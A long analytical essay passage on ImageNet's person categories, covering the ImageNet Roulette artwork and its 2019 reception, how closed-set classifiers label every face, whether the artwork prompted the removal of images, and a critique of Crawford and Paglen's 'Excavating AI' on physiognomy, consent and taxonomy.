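Search engines and workers skew the visible categories too. Yang and colleagues found mainly women holding children under "mother" and people with bees under "beekeeper". A search engine would rarely return a picture of a mother without her children, and a worker who saw one could not tell that she was a mother. The maintainers later asked people to rate how easily each label calls up a mental picture, and used the scores to find categories that are hard to picture, such as "philanthropist".

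### How the builders explain it, and what their critics say

In 2019 ImageNet's builders told Barber that the offensive categories had got in because the task was so large, with 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate pictures. Yang and colleagues add that the team had to automate the work because of its size, using software to download the pictures and assign them to workers. A noun could therefore go from WordNet to a finished category without anyone on the team reading it.

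This explains the bad pictures better than the bad words. A small team couldn't look through 160 million pictures, but one person spending ten seconds on each of the 2,832 person categories could have checked them all in about eight hours. At the same pace, one person could have checked all 80,000 of WordNet's noun synsets in less than six working weeks. When Yang and colleagues invited the public to report bad categories, they called the number left to check "relatively small".

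Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who has studied bias in ImageNet, gave Barber two other reasons. One was that many of WordNet's terms were acceptable when the compilers recorded them and had become offensive since. That may be true of some words, but "loser" was already an insult in 1985. His more convincing reason was that researchers in 2009 were still struggling to get programs to recognise objects at all, and were surprised when neural networks succeeded a few years later. The ImageNet team therefore had little reason to worry about how a working program might label people.

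Denton and colleagues look for the cause in how the builders thought about categories. They argue that the builders assumed a visual world already divided into clear concepts, and they trace this assumption to WordNet. They base this partly on the builders' wording. Deng and his co-authors wrote that search results were about 10% accurate and that workers would "verify" each picture, as if every picture had one correct answer. Denton and colleagues also find that ImageNet's papers hardly discuss how a noun relates to the pictures meant to show it.

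Denton and colleagues also extend Bowker and Star's worry about classifications to datasets, which researchers who use them every day come to treat as neutral. The group had made this argument a year earlier in *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020). It also applies to WordNet, which by 2007 was more than twenty years old and had versions in many other languages. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* describes Li as "in awe of WordNet". A computer scientist who admired it that much could easily treat its list of nouns as settled science and forget that a few lexicographers had decided what went under "person".

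The builders' assumption was correct for whippets, since a picture either contains one or doesn't. Deng and colleagues were also less naive than their critics suggest. They knew that workers disagreed and designed the voting rule to account for it. Their search of the glosses shows they also knew that some of WordNet's words didn't belong in the dataset.

But the way the builders searched for offensive words supports Denton and colleagues. They relied on notes that WordNet's compilers had written for people looking up words. With tens of thousands of synsets, it made sense to want a check that a computer could run. They probably thought this one was good enough because they trusted the dictionary.

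## ImageNet Roulette and the events of 2019

Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford had a classifier trained only on ImageNet's person categories and put it on a website called ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photograph and see how the classifier labeled it. The website spread across Twitter in September 2019. In the same week, ImageNet's maintainers announced that they would remove just over half of the pictures in the person categories. They had begun their work a year earlier, although several news outlets reported that the artwork had caused the removal.

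### How the tool worked

Leif Ryge, a developer at Paglen's studio, wrote the software, which used Caffe, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, for training neural networks. According to the site's page, *ImageNet Roulette*, the training data left out proper nouns and any category with fewer than 100 pictures. "Proper nouns" must have meant the names of individuals, because "Uzbek" stayed on the list. The page gives the number of labels as over 2,500, while Barber counts 2,395 categories. By either count, the tool kept most of the 2,832 person categories.

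When a user uploaded a picture, the software ran a face detector and passed each face it found to the classifier. It then returned the picture with a box around each face and a label. If it found no face, it classified the whole picture and put the label in the top left corner, so every picture got a label. BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* reports that some users uploaded pictures of their pets, which presumably got labels too. The site also printed WordNet's definition next to the label, as in "nonsmoker: a person who does not smoke tobacco".

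ImageNet Roulette used a trained neural network, which labels a new picture using only its weights and doesn't look up other photographs. Nobody could therefore trace a user's label back to particular photographs or to the workers who had approved them. The BBC incorrectly explained that the tool matched a selfie to similar photographs in a library and showed the tag that workers had most often given them.

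The face detector may have made the results worse. A crop around a trumpeter's face, for example, cuts out most of the trumpet. Crawford and Paglen write that the model learned from ImageNet's images and labels, and they don't mention cropping the training images. If Ryge trained it on whole photographs, the classifier had to label people's occupations from crops that left out the clothes and equipment it had learned to rely on.

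### Why every face got a label

ImageNet Roulette was a closed-set classifier, which means it could only output labels from a fixed list, with no option for "none of these". A classifier gives each label a score, which can be any number, and usually converts the scores to probabilities with a rule called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The table shows this for three labels with made-up scores.

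| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grinner | 2.0 | 7.39 | 63% |
| nonsmoker | 1.0 | 2.72 | 23% |
| psycholinguist | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% |

The program would return "grinner". Suppose someone then uploads a picture of a cat, and the scores drop to −8.0, −9.0 and −9.5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, and the gaps haven't changed, so the probabilities are still 63%, 23% and 14%. The program returns "grinner" again. The probabilities have to add up to 100% even when every label is wrong, so 63% only means that "grinner" scored higher than the other two.

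When there are more than two thousand labels, the top-scoring one can still have a very low probability. Suppose one of 2,395 labels scores 3 points higher than the rest, which are all tied. It is about twenty times as probable as any other label, but its probability is only 0.8%. A user could not have known this, because the sample results on the site show a label and a gloss but no probability.

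When the leading labels are this close, a slightly different photograph can change which one ranks first. That may be why ImageNet Roulette labeled Barber both a "psycholinguist" and a cipher, "a person of no influence".

A programmer can prevent such guesses by setting a threshold, so that the program returns a label only if its probability is at least, for example, 50%. Neither the site's page nor the essay by Crawford and Paglen mentions a threshold, and both describe a tool that labels whatever it receives, so ImageNet Roulette probably had none. A threshold would have removed many of the random labels, but perhaps not the cruel ones. If the pictures under "convict" share a visible feature, a classifier can give that label a high probability for anyone whose photograph has the same feature.

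### What users received

Know Your Meme's *ImageNet Roulette* reports that on Sunday 15 September a Twitter user posted a photograph of herself with a label that began "stunner, knockout, beauty" and listed seven more synonyms. ImageNet Roulette was soon producing more than 100,000 labels an hour, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019).

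Many of the labels were harmless. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reports that the tool labelled a photograph of John F. Kennedy "politician" and one of Joe Biden "grinner". It wrongly labelled Andrew Yang, another presidential candidate in the same picture as Biden, a "Buddhist". *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that it labelled Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, a "demagogue". The BBC lists "Batman" among the labels, which probably meant a British officer's servant rather than the superhero, since the tool had no proper nouns.

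Other people got much worse labels. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a photograph of himself smiling and was labelled "wrongdoer, offender". He tweeted that he might have a bad sense of humour but didn't think this was "particularly funny". Newcomb found that other people with darker skin had been labelled "convict" and "first offender". The technology reporter Julia Carrie Wong, who is biracial, got two slurs for East Asian people. Silicon Republic quotes her as saying that people usually guess she is any ethnicity but Chinese, and that it was strange to have technology affirm her identity with a slur. According to Business Insider, Stephen Bush of the *New Statesman* was among the people of colour who noticed that some of the terms were racist.

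*Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) quotes a Black user who tried various pictures in ImageNet Roulette and got only four labels. All four were words for Black people, and two were dated and offensive. As an example of how the tool treated white people, Ruiz describes an editor at *The Verge* who was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant".

The NBC News reporter Alex Johnson writes in *Everyday people* that, in the results users posted, white people mostly got occupations, people with darker skin often got words for race, and women often got words for their looks. He adds that "even just dark pictures of anyone" could get a racial label, which suggests that the classifier was partly responding to how dark the photograph was.

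The list of labels can't explain this pattern by itself, because ImageNet also had a category for white people. One possible explanation is that the pictures under a racial term had little in common except skin colour, so the classifier learned to rely on skin colour, while the pictures under many occupations showed mostly white people. None of the news reports tested this.

The evidence for the pattern is also anecdotal. Nobody drew a sample of the labels, and people are more likely to post a label that is funny or shocking than one like "computer user". In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) found 2,813 tweets about ImageNet Roulette among those they collected on four disputes over biased software. At its busiest, the tool produced more labels than that in two minutes. To find out whether it treated groups differently,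 someone would have to run it on comparable photographs of people from each group and count the labels. The anecdotes do show that it gave slurs and accusations to real people, which it did regularly, according to a warning on the site.

### Whether the tool was a fair test

The maintainers told Barber that researchers rarely used ImageNet's pictures of people, since most worked with the challenge subset. Peter Skomoroch, an investor who had been principal data scientist at LinkedIn, called ImageNet Roulette "junk science". Johnson reports that Skomoroch accused the artists of deliberately building "a broken demo that gives bad results for shock value". Skomoroch wrote that researchers could and did study bias in real systems, and that ImageNet Roulette wasn't a real system.

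Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that people typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. They call ImageNet Roulette an experiment to see what would happen if a model learned only from the person categories, and write that the offensive results were "by design". Their aim was to show what the data contained. On the *ImageNet Roulette* page of his studio's website, Paglen says the project lets the training set "speak for itself".

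Skomoroch is right that the tool doesn't show how products treat people. Some press coverage blurred the difference. The New Daily went from discussing the labels to discussing police facial recognition, but those systems are usually designed to match a face to a known person, not to choose from a list of nouns. Ruiz referred to "the artificial intelligence used by ImageNet", although ImageNet is a dataset.

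The artists' reply is convincing as evidence about the data. The classifier could return only labels from its list, which came from ImageNet. The tool left out categories with fewer than 100 pictures, so each slur that Wong received must have been the label of a category with at least 100.

"Speak for itself" goes too far, because the label a person got also depended on how the tool cropped the picture, its lack of a threshold and how Ryge trained the model. Another classifier trained on the same pictures might have called Kima a "grinner". His result shows that "wrongdoer, offender" was one of ImageNet's categories, but it is much weaker evidence that ImageNet's pictures would lead any classifier to choose that label for him.

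In a notice on *ImageNet Roulette*, the artists wrote that they had also struggled with whether to show people the slurs at all, since they couldn't expose the terms without displaying them. They decided it was better for people to see the labels than to keep accepting them unknowingly. Unlike the people in ImageNet's photographs, users had at least chosen to upload their pictures.

### Lyons's objections to the exhibitions

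ImageNet Roulette was also an installation in *Training Humans*, an exhibition of pictures from datasets that ran at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan from 12 September 2019 to 24 February 2020. A related show, *Making Faces*, was part of a Prada event in Paris in January 2020. Both shows included photographs from JAFFE, a set of facial expressions posed by ten Japanese women in 1996. Michael Lyons, one of the three researchers who made JAFFE, objected to this in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020).

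Lyons's main complaint is about consent. The women in JAFFE had agreed to let researchers use their pictures only for non-commercial scientific research, and nobody asked them or the researchers about an art show. Lyons makes the same complaint about two other sets in the exhibitions, whose makers had also obtained consent on fixed terms. Visitors and press photographers took pictures of the displays, and a photograph that clearly showed one of the JAFFE women went on sale at Getty Images. She was shocked when Lyons told her, and he needed several days of emails and phone calls to get the photograph taken down.

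According to Lyons, the Fondazione Prada and the artists answered that the exhibitions counted as non-commercial scientific research. He replies that visitors to the Milan show had to buy tickets, that the museum shop sold a catalogue containing the pictures, and that the Paris show took place at the restaurant Maxim's during a fashion event. Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who saw their own face in the exhibition could have it removed. Lyons objects that consent has to come first. He did not notice how widely the JAFFE pictures had spread until August 2020, after both shows had closed.

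Lyons also disputes Crawford and Paglen's claim that JAFFE was made to help machines recognise emotions. In a follow-up, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he explains that his group made the pictures to test a mathematical model of how people perceive faces. Sixty Japanese women rated each picture for six expressions, and the researchers compared the ratings with the model. A file that comes with the pictures warns that an expression is never purely one emotion. Crawford and Paglen were wrong about why JAFFE was made, but Lyons accepts that other researchers later used it to train programs to recognise emotions.

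According to Lyons, the artists had not acknowledged the errors by 2021 and had republished the essay almost unchanged in a Liverpool Biennial publication and in the journal *AI & Society*. He adds that the version on the journal's website had been retracted by the middle of that year, but he gives no reason.

Lyons has a stake in the dispute, but his objection about consent is hard to answer. Crawford and Paglen criticise ImageNet's builders for taking people's selfies and holiday photographs without their knowledge. A defender could fairly say that critics shouldn't need permission from a dataset's owners to show the public its labels and the kinds of picture it contains, but this doesn't require recognisable faces. The artists evidently knew how to avoid showing them, since they redacted the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their essay. The dispute over JAFFE doesn't affect the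 evidence about ImageNet's person labels, some of which Lyons himself calls "bizarre and demeaning".

### Whether the artwork caused the removal

The dates don't support the claim that the ImageNet Roulette app led to the removal of images from ImageNet. The *Dazed* headline "Viral AI selfie app gets thousands of racist images pulled from internet" (Yalcinkaya, 1 October 2019) credits the app with the removal, and *Smithsonian* magazine calls the maintainers' announcement "ImageNet's reversal". The claim also appears in academic research, where Li and colleagues write that about 600,000 images were removed "as a result of the project" and the attention it received.

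| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The maintainers' project begins, with money from the US National Science Foundation | Yang and colleagues |
| 12 January 2019 | Crawford and Paglen give a public talk in Berlin | Lyons |
| January 2019 | The maintainers disable downloads of the full dataset; some person categories are gone by the 24th | Yang and colleagues; Crawford and Paglen |
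| March 2019 | A physical version of ImageNet Roulette opens | Li and colleagues |
| August 2019 | The maintainers submit their paper for peer review | Yang and colleagues |
| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan | Crawford and Paglen |
| 16 September 2019 | Twitter users share the online tool widely | Business Insider |
| 17 September 2019 | The maintainers announce their plan to remove categories | Yang and colleagues |
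| 19 September 2019 | Date on the essay *Excavating AI*, which NBC News says appeared a day earlier | Crawford and Paglen; Johnson |
| 27 September 2019 | The artists take the online tool down | *ImageNet Roulette* |

When ImageNet Roulette went viral, the full dataset had been unavailable for download from the official ImageNet site for about eight months. The maintainers had already rated the person categories and submitted a paper on the results. Their announcement on 17 September established which pictures would be permanently removed. *Dazed* was wrong to call all 600,000 images racist, because the maintainers were removing every picture under a label they considered offensive or merely sensitive, including labels for religion.

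The artists could still have influenced the maintainers before the tool was famous. They had been studying training sets for about two years by September 2019, so they had probably started before the maintainers' project did. The Berlin talk came less than two weeks before 24 January, the date by which Crawford and Paglen say some categories had disappeared. But the talk came four months after the maintainers' project began, and Lyons cites it for what it said about the psychologist Paul Ekman, without saying whether it covered ImageNet.

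The two groups had some contact. Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the maintainers, among the people who gave them feedback, technical support, research contributions or conversation. They don't say when they were in contact with her or what they discussed. Yang and colleagues insist that they alone "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work. The artists may have encouraged the maintainers or given them ideas, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and the project's start date makes it unlikely that the artists prompted it.

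The artwork more plausibly affected when the maintainers announced their plan. They published their post the day after the tool spread on Twitter, while their paper was still under review. They say in the post's first sentence that the work was theirs alone and had started a year before, which reads like a reply to people crediting someone else. Ruiz, whose headline links the removal to the art project, notes that the post doesn't mention the artwork and came out five days after the exhibition opened. The maintainers give no reason for the post's timing, so this remains a guess.

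The artists' closing notice encouraged the press version. Under a heading stating that *ImageNet Roulette* "has achieved its goals", they wrote that the maintainers were acting "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was", although their own essay describes pictures disappearing in January. They didn't claim that the tool caused the removal, but a reader could easily infer that it did.

The maintainers also contributed to the confusion by not explaining the January shutdown when it happened. They posted only a notice that the website was under maintenance. Paglen told Barber he was surprised that so much of a historically important database had vanished "without anybody saying anything". Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student at the University of Waterloo, had asked the ImageNet team for the data earlier that year and got no reply. He assumed the old website was having technical problems.

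## The argument of "Excavating AI"

ImageNet Roulette showed that some of ImageNet's labels for people were cruel or absurd. In the essay they published alongside it, Crawford and Paglen go further and argue that removing those labels wouldn't fix the dataset. They had looked at hundreds of image collections, and ImageNet is their main example of faults they consider typical of widely used training sets.

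They don't set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A training set has three layers: a taxonomy, the categories within it, and the individual labelled images. At every layer, its makers take decisions that other people could reasonably dispute.
2. Training a classifier on the set assumes that each concept is fixed, that everything under it shares an essence, and that the essence is visible.
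3. When the pictures show people, this is the assumption behind physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies.
4. Nobody can choose categories and labels from a neutral standpoint.
5. So deleting offensive terms, or balancing the groups of people in the pictures, can't repair the practice.

You can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, which is more or less what ImageNet's maintainers do.

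### Three layers of decisions

The taxonomy is the whole scheme, including its links, such as the one WordNet's compilers drew from "sensualist" to "bisexual". The categories are the individual headings. In discussing them, Crawford and Paglen borrow the linguist George Lakoff's idea that "apple" is more of a noun than "light", and "light" more than "health". Nouns also range from the descriptive to the judgmental, but ImageNet's builders tried to find pictures for all of them in the same way.

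The bottom layer consists of individual labeled pictures. One photograph, labeled "toy", shows a dark-skinned toddler in torn, dirty clothes holding a sooty doll. The label is correct, and a program meant to find toys needs pictures like this one. But most people would notice the child first, so even a correct label involves a choice about which part of a picture matters.

So the premise holds for ImageNet, if "disputable" means that a sensible person could have chosen differently. Crawford and Paglen go further, writing that every layer is "infused with politics". *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (2024), on art made with machine learning, takes a similar view for granted and states that datasets encode the world views of the people who made them. That suggests more planning than went into ImageNet, since its builders may never have read the list of person categories.

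Crawford and Paglen use JAFFE, the set of posed facial expressions, to introduce the three layers, but it is a poor example. They claim that it contains implicit assertions, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to what she feels. Lyons, who helped to make JAFFE, calls these assertions straw men. JAFFE's labels record which expression the researchers asked for, and its ratings record what viewers thought they saw. When the women posed fear, viewers gave fear the highest rating in only 25% of cases. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger. Lyons and his colleagues measured and published this disagreement, which suggests they did not think every face had one correct reading.

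His reply shows that you can't work out what a dataset's makers believed from its folders and labels without also reading what they wrote. ImageNet's builders did write about their labels as simply correct or incorrect, which supports Crawford and Paglen's argument.

Lyons also objects to treating all these collections as the same kind of dataset. Researchers photographed JAFFE's volunteers in a laboratory for a particular experiment, whereas ImageNet's builders gathered pictures in bulk from the web, so a criticism of one may not apply to the other.

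### Essence or correlation

According to Crawford and Paglen, the method assumes that a concept has "some kind of essence that unites each instance". This is wrong as a description of how classifiers work. A classifier can use any feature that helps it reproduce the recorded label, whether or not every picture in the category has it. Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances. A neural network could still learn to recognise pictures of games, perhaps by using boards for some and balls for others.

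An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a classifier can learn a label for people without finding an essence that those people share. They trained one on 143 categories of person whose labels they had judged inoffensive. For labels that people had rated as hard to picture, its answer matched the recorded label 53.0% of the time, compared with about 0.7% for random guessing. The match rate was 89% for "Ancient", where many of the pictures showed ancient objects.

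A weaker version of the premise still holds. A classifier estimates P(recorded label | picture), the probability that the dataset's makers would have given a picture that label. Someone who uses it on a stranger wants P(true description | picture). For whippets the two are nearly the same, because workers can see whether a dog is a whippet. For "snob" they may be unrelated, and a classifier could match every label in that category without providing any evidence about who is a snob.

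To trust a model that labels a new face "snob", you have to believe that snobbery reliably correlates with something a camera can record, though that something needn't be an essence. ImageNet provides no evidence of such a correlation, because nobody checked whether the people pictured under "snob" were snobs.

A correlation alone is also a weak defence, because without an explanation for it, a user can't tell where it will stop holding. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) describes several genetic, social and evolutionary explanations of how faces could reveal personality. None is generally accepted, and the paper argues that experiments on reading faces continue because of this lack of an agreed theory. *A Replication Study* (2019) reports that machine learning models can predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces,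 but that nobody knows how. Some researchers have proposed a biological cause, which others dispute. If the models were relying on how people groom themselves or pose, a correlation that held on a dating site might disappear in passport photographs.

Crawford and Paglen are wrong that a classifier needs essences, but they are right that using a classifier on people requires a link between the label and the person's appearance. For "trumpeter", the link is usually a visible trumpet, but nobody has shown that one exists for "loser" or "kleptomaniac".

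### The comparison with physiognomy

*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who in 1778 defined physiognomy as identifying the constitution of someone's mind and heart from the form of the body, mainly the face, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". On this definition, a smile doesn't count as evidence, and presumably clothing doesn't either.

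Crawford and Paglen found the label "kleptomaniac" on an ImageNet picture of a young woman on a beach towel. This comes close to physiognomy, because the label names a mental disorder and the only evidence is how she looks. "Scuba diver", by contrast, describes what a person is doing, and the mask and tank are evidence for it. "Debtor" falls somewhere between the two, since a photograph can't support it but it concerns money rather than character. A classifier trained on whole photographs might also be responding to the beach towel instead of the woman's face, which would be a different kind of bad inference.

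Crawford and Paglen make a good joke about ImageNet's separate categories for assistant and associate professors, as though a promotion would alter someone's "biometric signature". But the joke is weak evidence of what ImageNet's builders believed, since they had both categories because WordNet had both nouns. The builders had no theory that bodies reveal character, unlike nineteenth-century physiognomists such as Francis Galton and Cesare Lombroso, who collected measurements and photographs to support one.

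A newer definition is based on what a system does. *Facing Identity* (2024) takes the term "physiognomic AI" from Stark and Hutson, who apply it to software that infers such things as character, capabilities or "future social outcomes" from people's physical or behavioural characteristics. *Facing Identity* notes that no known biological mechanism links facial features to innate traits of identity. The clearest examples are systems built to make these inferences, such as the algorithm criticised in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022), which rates how trustworthy a face is. Nobody designed ImageNet for this, but a classifier that labels a photograph of a smiling man "wrongdoer, offender" also fits Stark and Hutson's description.

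The comparison therefore works for ImageNet's many labels for character, diagnosis and criminality, but not for labels that depend on clothing or equipment, so it can't support a conclusion about labelling people in general.

### Whether "scuba diver" is a counterexample

Readers of the essay can easily run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from ImageNet | Does it apply to "scuba diver"? |
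|---|---|---|
| Some labels are insulting | The list of labels, which includes slurs and "bad person" | No |
| Some labels name things a picture can't show | "Debtor", "philanthropist", and the objects under "Ancient" | No |
| Any labelling of people is an exercise of power | Strangers chose the labels, and the people in the pictures had no say | Disputed |

Anyone who reads the list can confirm that some labels are insulting. Yang and colleagues accept this, and also that many labels name things a photograph can't show. Crawford and Paglen also claim that labelling people is always an exercise of power. ImageNet alone can't establish this, because it is only one dataset, made in one way, so they rely on a general view of what it means to name things. They write that creating a category divides up "an almost infinitely complex universe" and makes the category seem more real.

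"Scuba diver" looks like a good counterexample. Anyone can see from the picture whether the label fits, and most divers would be happy with it. People rated it 5.0 out of 5 for how easily it calls up a mental picture. It also has very little to do with anyone's body. Diving gear covers so much of the wearer that workers who later recorded the gender of the people shown marked "unsure" for 16.5% of its pictures.

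Crawford and Paglen could answer that somebody still chose the noun, and that the choice matters. Yang and colleagues themselves wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". The noun classifies people by what they were doing when the picture was taken. In ImageNet, a tourist photographed on the only dive she ever makes is a "scuba diver", and she may never learn that her picture is there. On this view, the objection holds even though the label is harmless, because other people decided how to classify her.

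This answer shows that the builders had power over the tourist, but not that the label wronged her. If every label is an exercise of power, then power doesn't distinguish "scuba diver" from a slur, and someone deciding which categories to delete needs another test. Crawford and Paglen evidently have one in mind, since they write of a "sliding spectrum" from labels like "trumpeter" to slurs. In the tourist's case, they object mostly that nobody asked her.

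### Whether one taxonomy can be better than another

Bowker and Star had already argued that every classification favours some point of view. Some classifications can still be better than others. Crawford and Paglen seem to agree, because they describe the Library of Congress's 1972 change to its heading for books on homosexuality as something campaigners "finally" achieved. The new heading wasn't neutral either, but it was better. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) cites the library scholar Hope Olson, who traces the search for "an overriding unity in language" in catalogues back to at least the nineteenth century, but librarians can revise a bad heading without first finding a neutral vocabulary.

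Crawford and Paglen's best point here is about who has the authority to label people. Their conclusion, titled "Who decides?", describes the Black sanitation workers who went on strike in Memphis in 1968 with signs that read "I AM A MAN", and the gay activists of the 1970s who adopted the pink triangle, a badge the Nazis had forced on prisoners. Both groups took control of how others represented them. The woman asleep on the plane can't do the same, because she doesn't know that ImageNet labels her a "snob", and she couldn't have contested the label when the builders published it. Replacing "snob" with a politer word would still give her no say in how she is labeled.

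This suggests a more modest reading of the claim that there is no technical fix, which is that editing the list without involving the people in the pictures can't give them a say. But a dataset's makers could ask people for their pictures, let them choose or reject a label, and remove pictures on request. Crawford and Paglen don't discuss whether such a dataset would meet their objections.

Nahum Brown, a philosopher, thinks Crawford never settled the matter. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, examines the chapter on classification in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), which develops the essay's argument, and asks whether she believes the problem has a solution. He finds five arguments in it. Three leave room for one:

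- More careful people could correct the categories.
- Correcting them would first require correcting injustices in society.
- People can't be reduced to things.

The other two don't:

- Drawing categories always encodes power.
- AI classification brings with it a "technical worldview" that reduces qualities to quantities.

Brown concludes that Crawford defends the argument from power most emphatically, although the text contains some support for each.

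He also notes that Crawford's remarks about naming would apply to any classification, with or without computers. He explains that AI differs because people take a program's labels for objective facts when they can't see who chose them. Library catalogues have this problem to a lesser degree, so Crawford's argument applies more strongly to AI. The problem can be partly fixed by telling users where the labels came from, as the ImageNet Roulette website did.

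### Deleting and balancing

Crawford and Paglen write that there is no "easy technical 'fix'" in changing the demographics, deleting offensive terms or seeking equal representation by skin tone. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, because it rules out only an easy fix. But they also write that the whole process of collecting, categorising and labelling images is "itself a form of politics", which suggests that a difficult fix wouldn't work either.

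Crawford and Paglen's evidence about balancing comes from datasets other than ImageNet. IBM's face recognition software often failed on people with darker skin, and in response the company published Diversity in Faces in 2019, a set of almost a million pictures from Flickr. It wanted an even spread of skin tones, ages, genders and facial structures. To get one, it added measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape, and had three online workers guess each person's age and gender, with male and female as the only options. IBM therefore measured people more closely and took more of their photographs without asking, in order to make the data fairer. Crawford and Paglen conclude that "diversity" here meant a wider range of skull shapes.

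UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 faces from the University of Tennessee, illustrates a different problem, which lies in the categories themselves. It has two genders and five races, the last of which is "Others". Adding more faces from every group would balance the numbers but would not change these categories.

The essay ends with a historical warning. Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote *The Mismeasure of Man*, pointed out that Lombroso's followers tended to be liberals and socialists who hoped science would make criminal justice more enlightened. Their good intentions and careful measurements didn't help, because nobody can tell from the shape of a head whether someone is a criminal. The comparison is fair for a label like "convict", because a more balanced set of photographs would still label people as criminals by their appearance, only more evenly across groups. It is less fair for IBM's original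 problem, because a program's failure to find a dark-skinned person's face is a mistake that can be checked, and more pictures of dark-skinned people may well make it less frequent.

Lyons, who disagrees with most of what the essay says about JAFFE, reaches a similar conclusion about surveillance. He writes that even if engineers and humanities scholars had solved every problem with the labels, a camera system that watches people would still give whoever runs it power over them, and he thinks "taxonomy fixes" will never change that. His reason is better than the essay's general one because it explains what is wrong with a particular use and doesn't apply to a program that sorts someone's own holiday photographs.

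### The maintainers' premise

Yang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the harm has causes in the data which people can identify and reduce. According to them, one cause is an out-of-date vocabulary, so the maintainers would delete unsafe categories. Another is the attempt to find pictures for every category, so the maintainers would advise against training on those that are hard to picture. The third is the unequal representation of groups within the pictures, so the maintainers would let users balance the people shown in the remaining categories.

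They treat the ethics of a particular application as a separate question. They use "safe" to mean only that a label isn't offensive in itself, and state that inferring the label from a photograph may still be impossible, useless or unethical. They also write that people may use accurate datasets with "malicious intent", and that everyone who works on a system, at every stage, is responsible for making it fair.

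In passages of *Atlas of AI* that Brown quotes, Crawford replies that the maintainers' focus on hateful categories "is not wrong" but avoids the larger system. She objects that they still support classifying people automatically from photographs, which is true of the categories they would keep. Brown adds that the maintainers' response reinforced the idea that a taxonomy can be neutral. That claim is hard to reconcile with their paper, in which they call offensiveness subjective and constantly changing, and ask the public to report labels they missed.

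The maintainers' approach has the advantage that other people can read the list of deleted categories, dispute a decision and propose another. Someone who believes only that all labelling is political has no particular reason to delete a slur before "trumpeter". The approach is weaker after the deletions, because it leaves the ethical judgment to users, many of whom want ImageNet only for pretraining and will never look at the categories. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each further step uncovered "deeper issues that remain unaddressed".

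The two sides differ mainly over those deeper issues. Enough work will deal with most of them if they are problems like another slur or another label for something a photo can't show, but that work wouldn't resolve the question of consent.

### Consent

Crawford and Paglen object that ImageNet's builders used people's photographs without their knowledge. This objection applies to someone labeled "trumpeter" as much as to someone labeled "loser", and even to a bystander in a picture of a fish. Deleting categories addresses it only for the people in the deleted pictures, and balancing doesn't address it for anyone whose picture remains. Yang and colleagues mention the privacy of the people shown but treat it as outside the scope of their paper.

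Lyons argues that copyright rules don't settle whether the person in a picture agreed to become research material. Researchers who collect pictures from the web appeal to fair use or to licences that allow copying, but the copyright usually belongs to the photographer. A defender of ImageNet's builders could also say that the photographs were already public and that asking permission for millions of them would have been impossible. That difficulty may only mean that nobody should have built a collection of people on that scale.

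The lack of consent is the essay's best support for its claim that editing the labels can't repair ImageNet. This objection is narrower than the argument about power. It would not apply if volunteers had supplied the pictures and agreed to their use, as JAFFE's did for scientific research, but Crawford and Paglen would presumably still call the labels political. Their own handling of JAFFE has somewhat weakened their authority on consent. In November 2021, the editor-in-chief of *AI & Society* removed one figure from the version they had published there in June and replaced part of another, citing concerns about copyright and consent.

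### What deletion destroys

Crawford and Paglen had mixed feelings about the disappearance of ImageNet's pictures of people in January 2019. Within months, Microsoft also withdrew about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University took down surveillance footage of its students. Crawford and Paglen write that these removals "may seem like a victory". But researchers had already downloaded the sets many times, and companies had trained systems on them. Those systems kept working, and outsiders could no longer examine the pictures and labels behind them.

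"Excavating AI" gives an example of what outsiders can't check when a full dataset isn't public. A team led by a Cambridge doctoral student built a drone system to spot violent people in crowds, and trained it on 2,000 images of 25 volunteers acting out punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting and strangling. In the videos, the volunteers stand far apart and exaggerate their gestures. Because the public couldn't download the full dataset, nobody outside the team could test how the system would treat a hug or a game. The team also hadn't published how often the system mistook harmless behaviour for violence.

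The same argument applies to ImageNet. If a hiring program trained on the full dataset treated some applicants strangely, an investigator would want to see which pictures it had learned from. "Excavating AI" also depended on access to the pictures, since a list of words would not have shown the woman labelled "snob".

But keeping the photographs as evidence conflicts with Crawford and Paglen's complaint about consent, because it means keeping pictures of people who never agreed to it, under labels that may insult them. Crawford and Paglen recognise the difficulty and leave it for further work. The labels are easier to preserve. Yang and colleagues published the identification numbers of the categories they judged unsafe, so anyone with a copy of WordNet can look up the words without the photographs. The pictures would need something like a restricted archive, open to researchers who explain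 what they want to check. Lyons made a similar change to JAFFE, which he used to share on trust and now provides only after vetting. Crawford and Paglen made their own backup of ImageNet before most of the deletions, which keeps the evidence but leaves two private individuals to decide who sees it.

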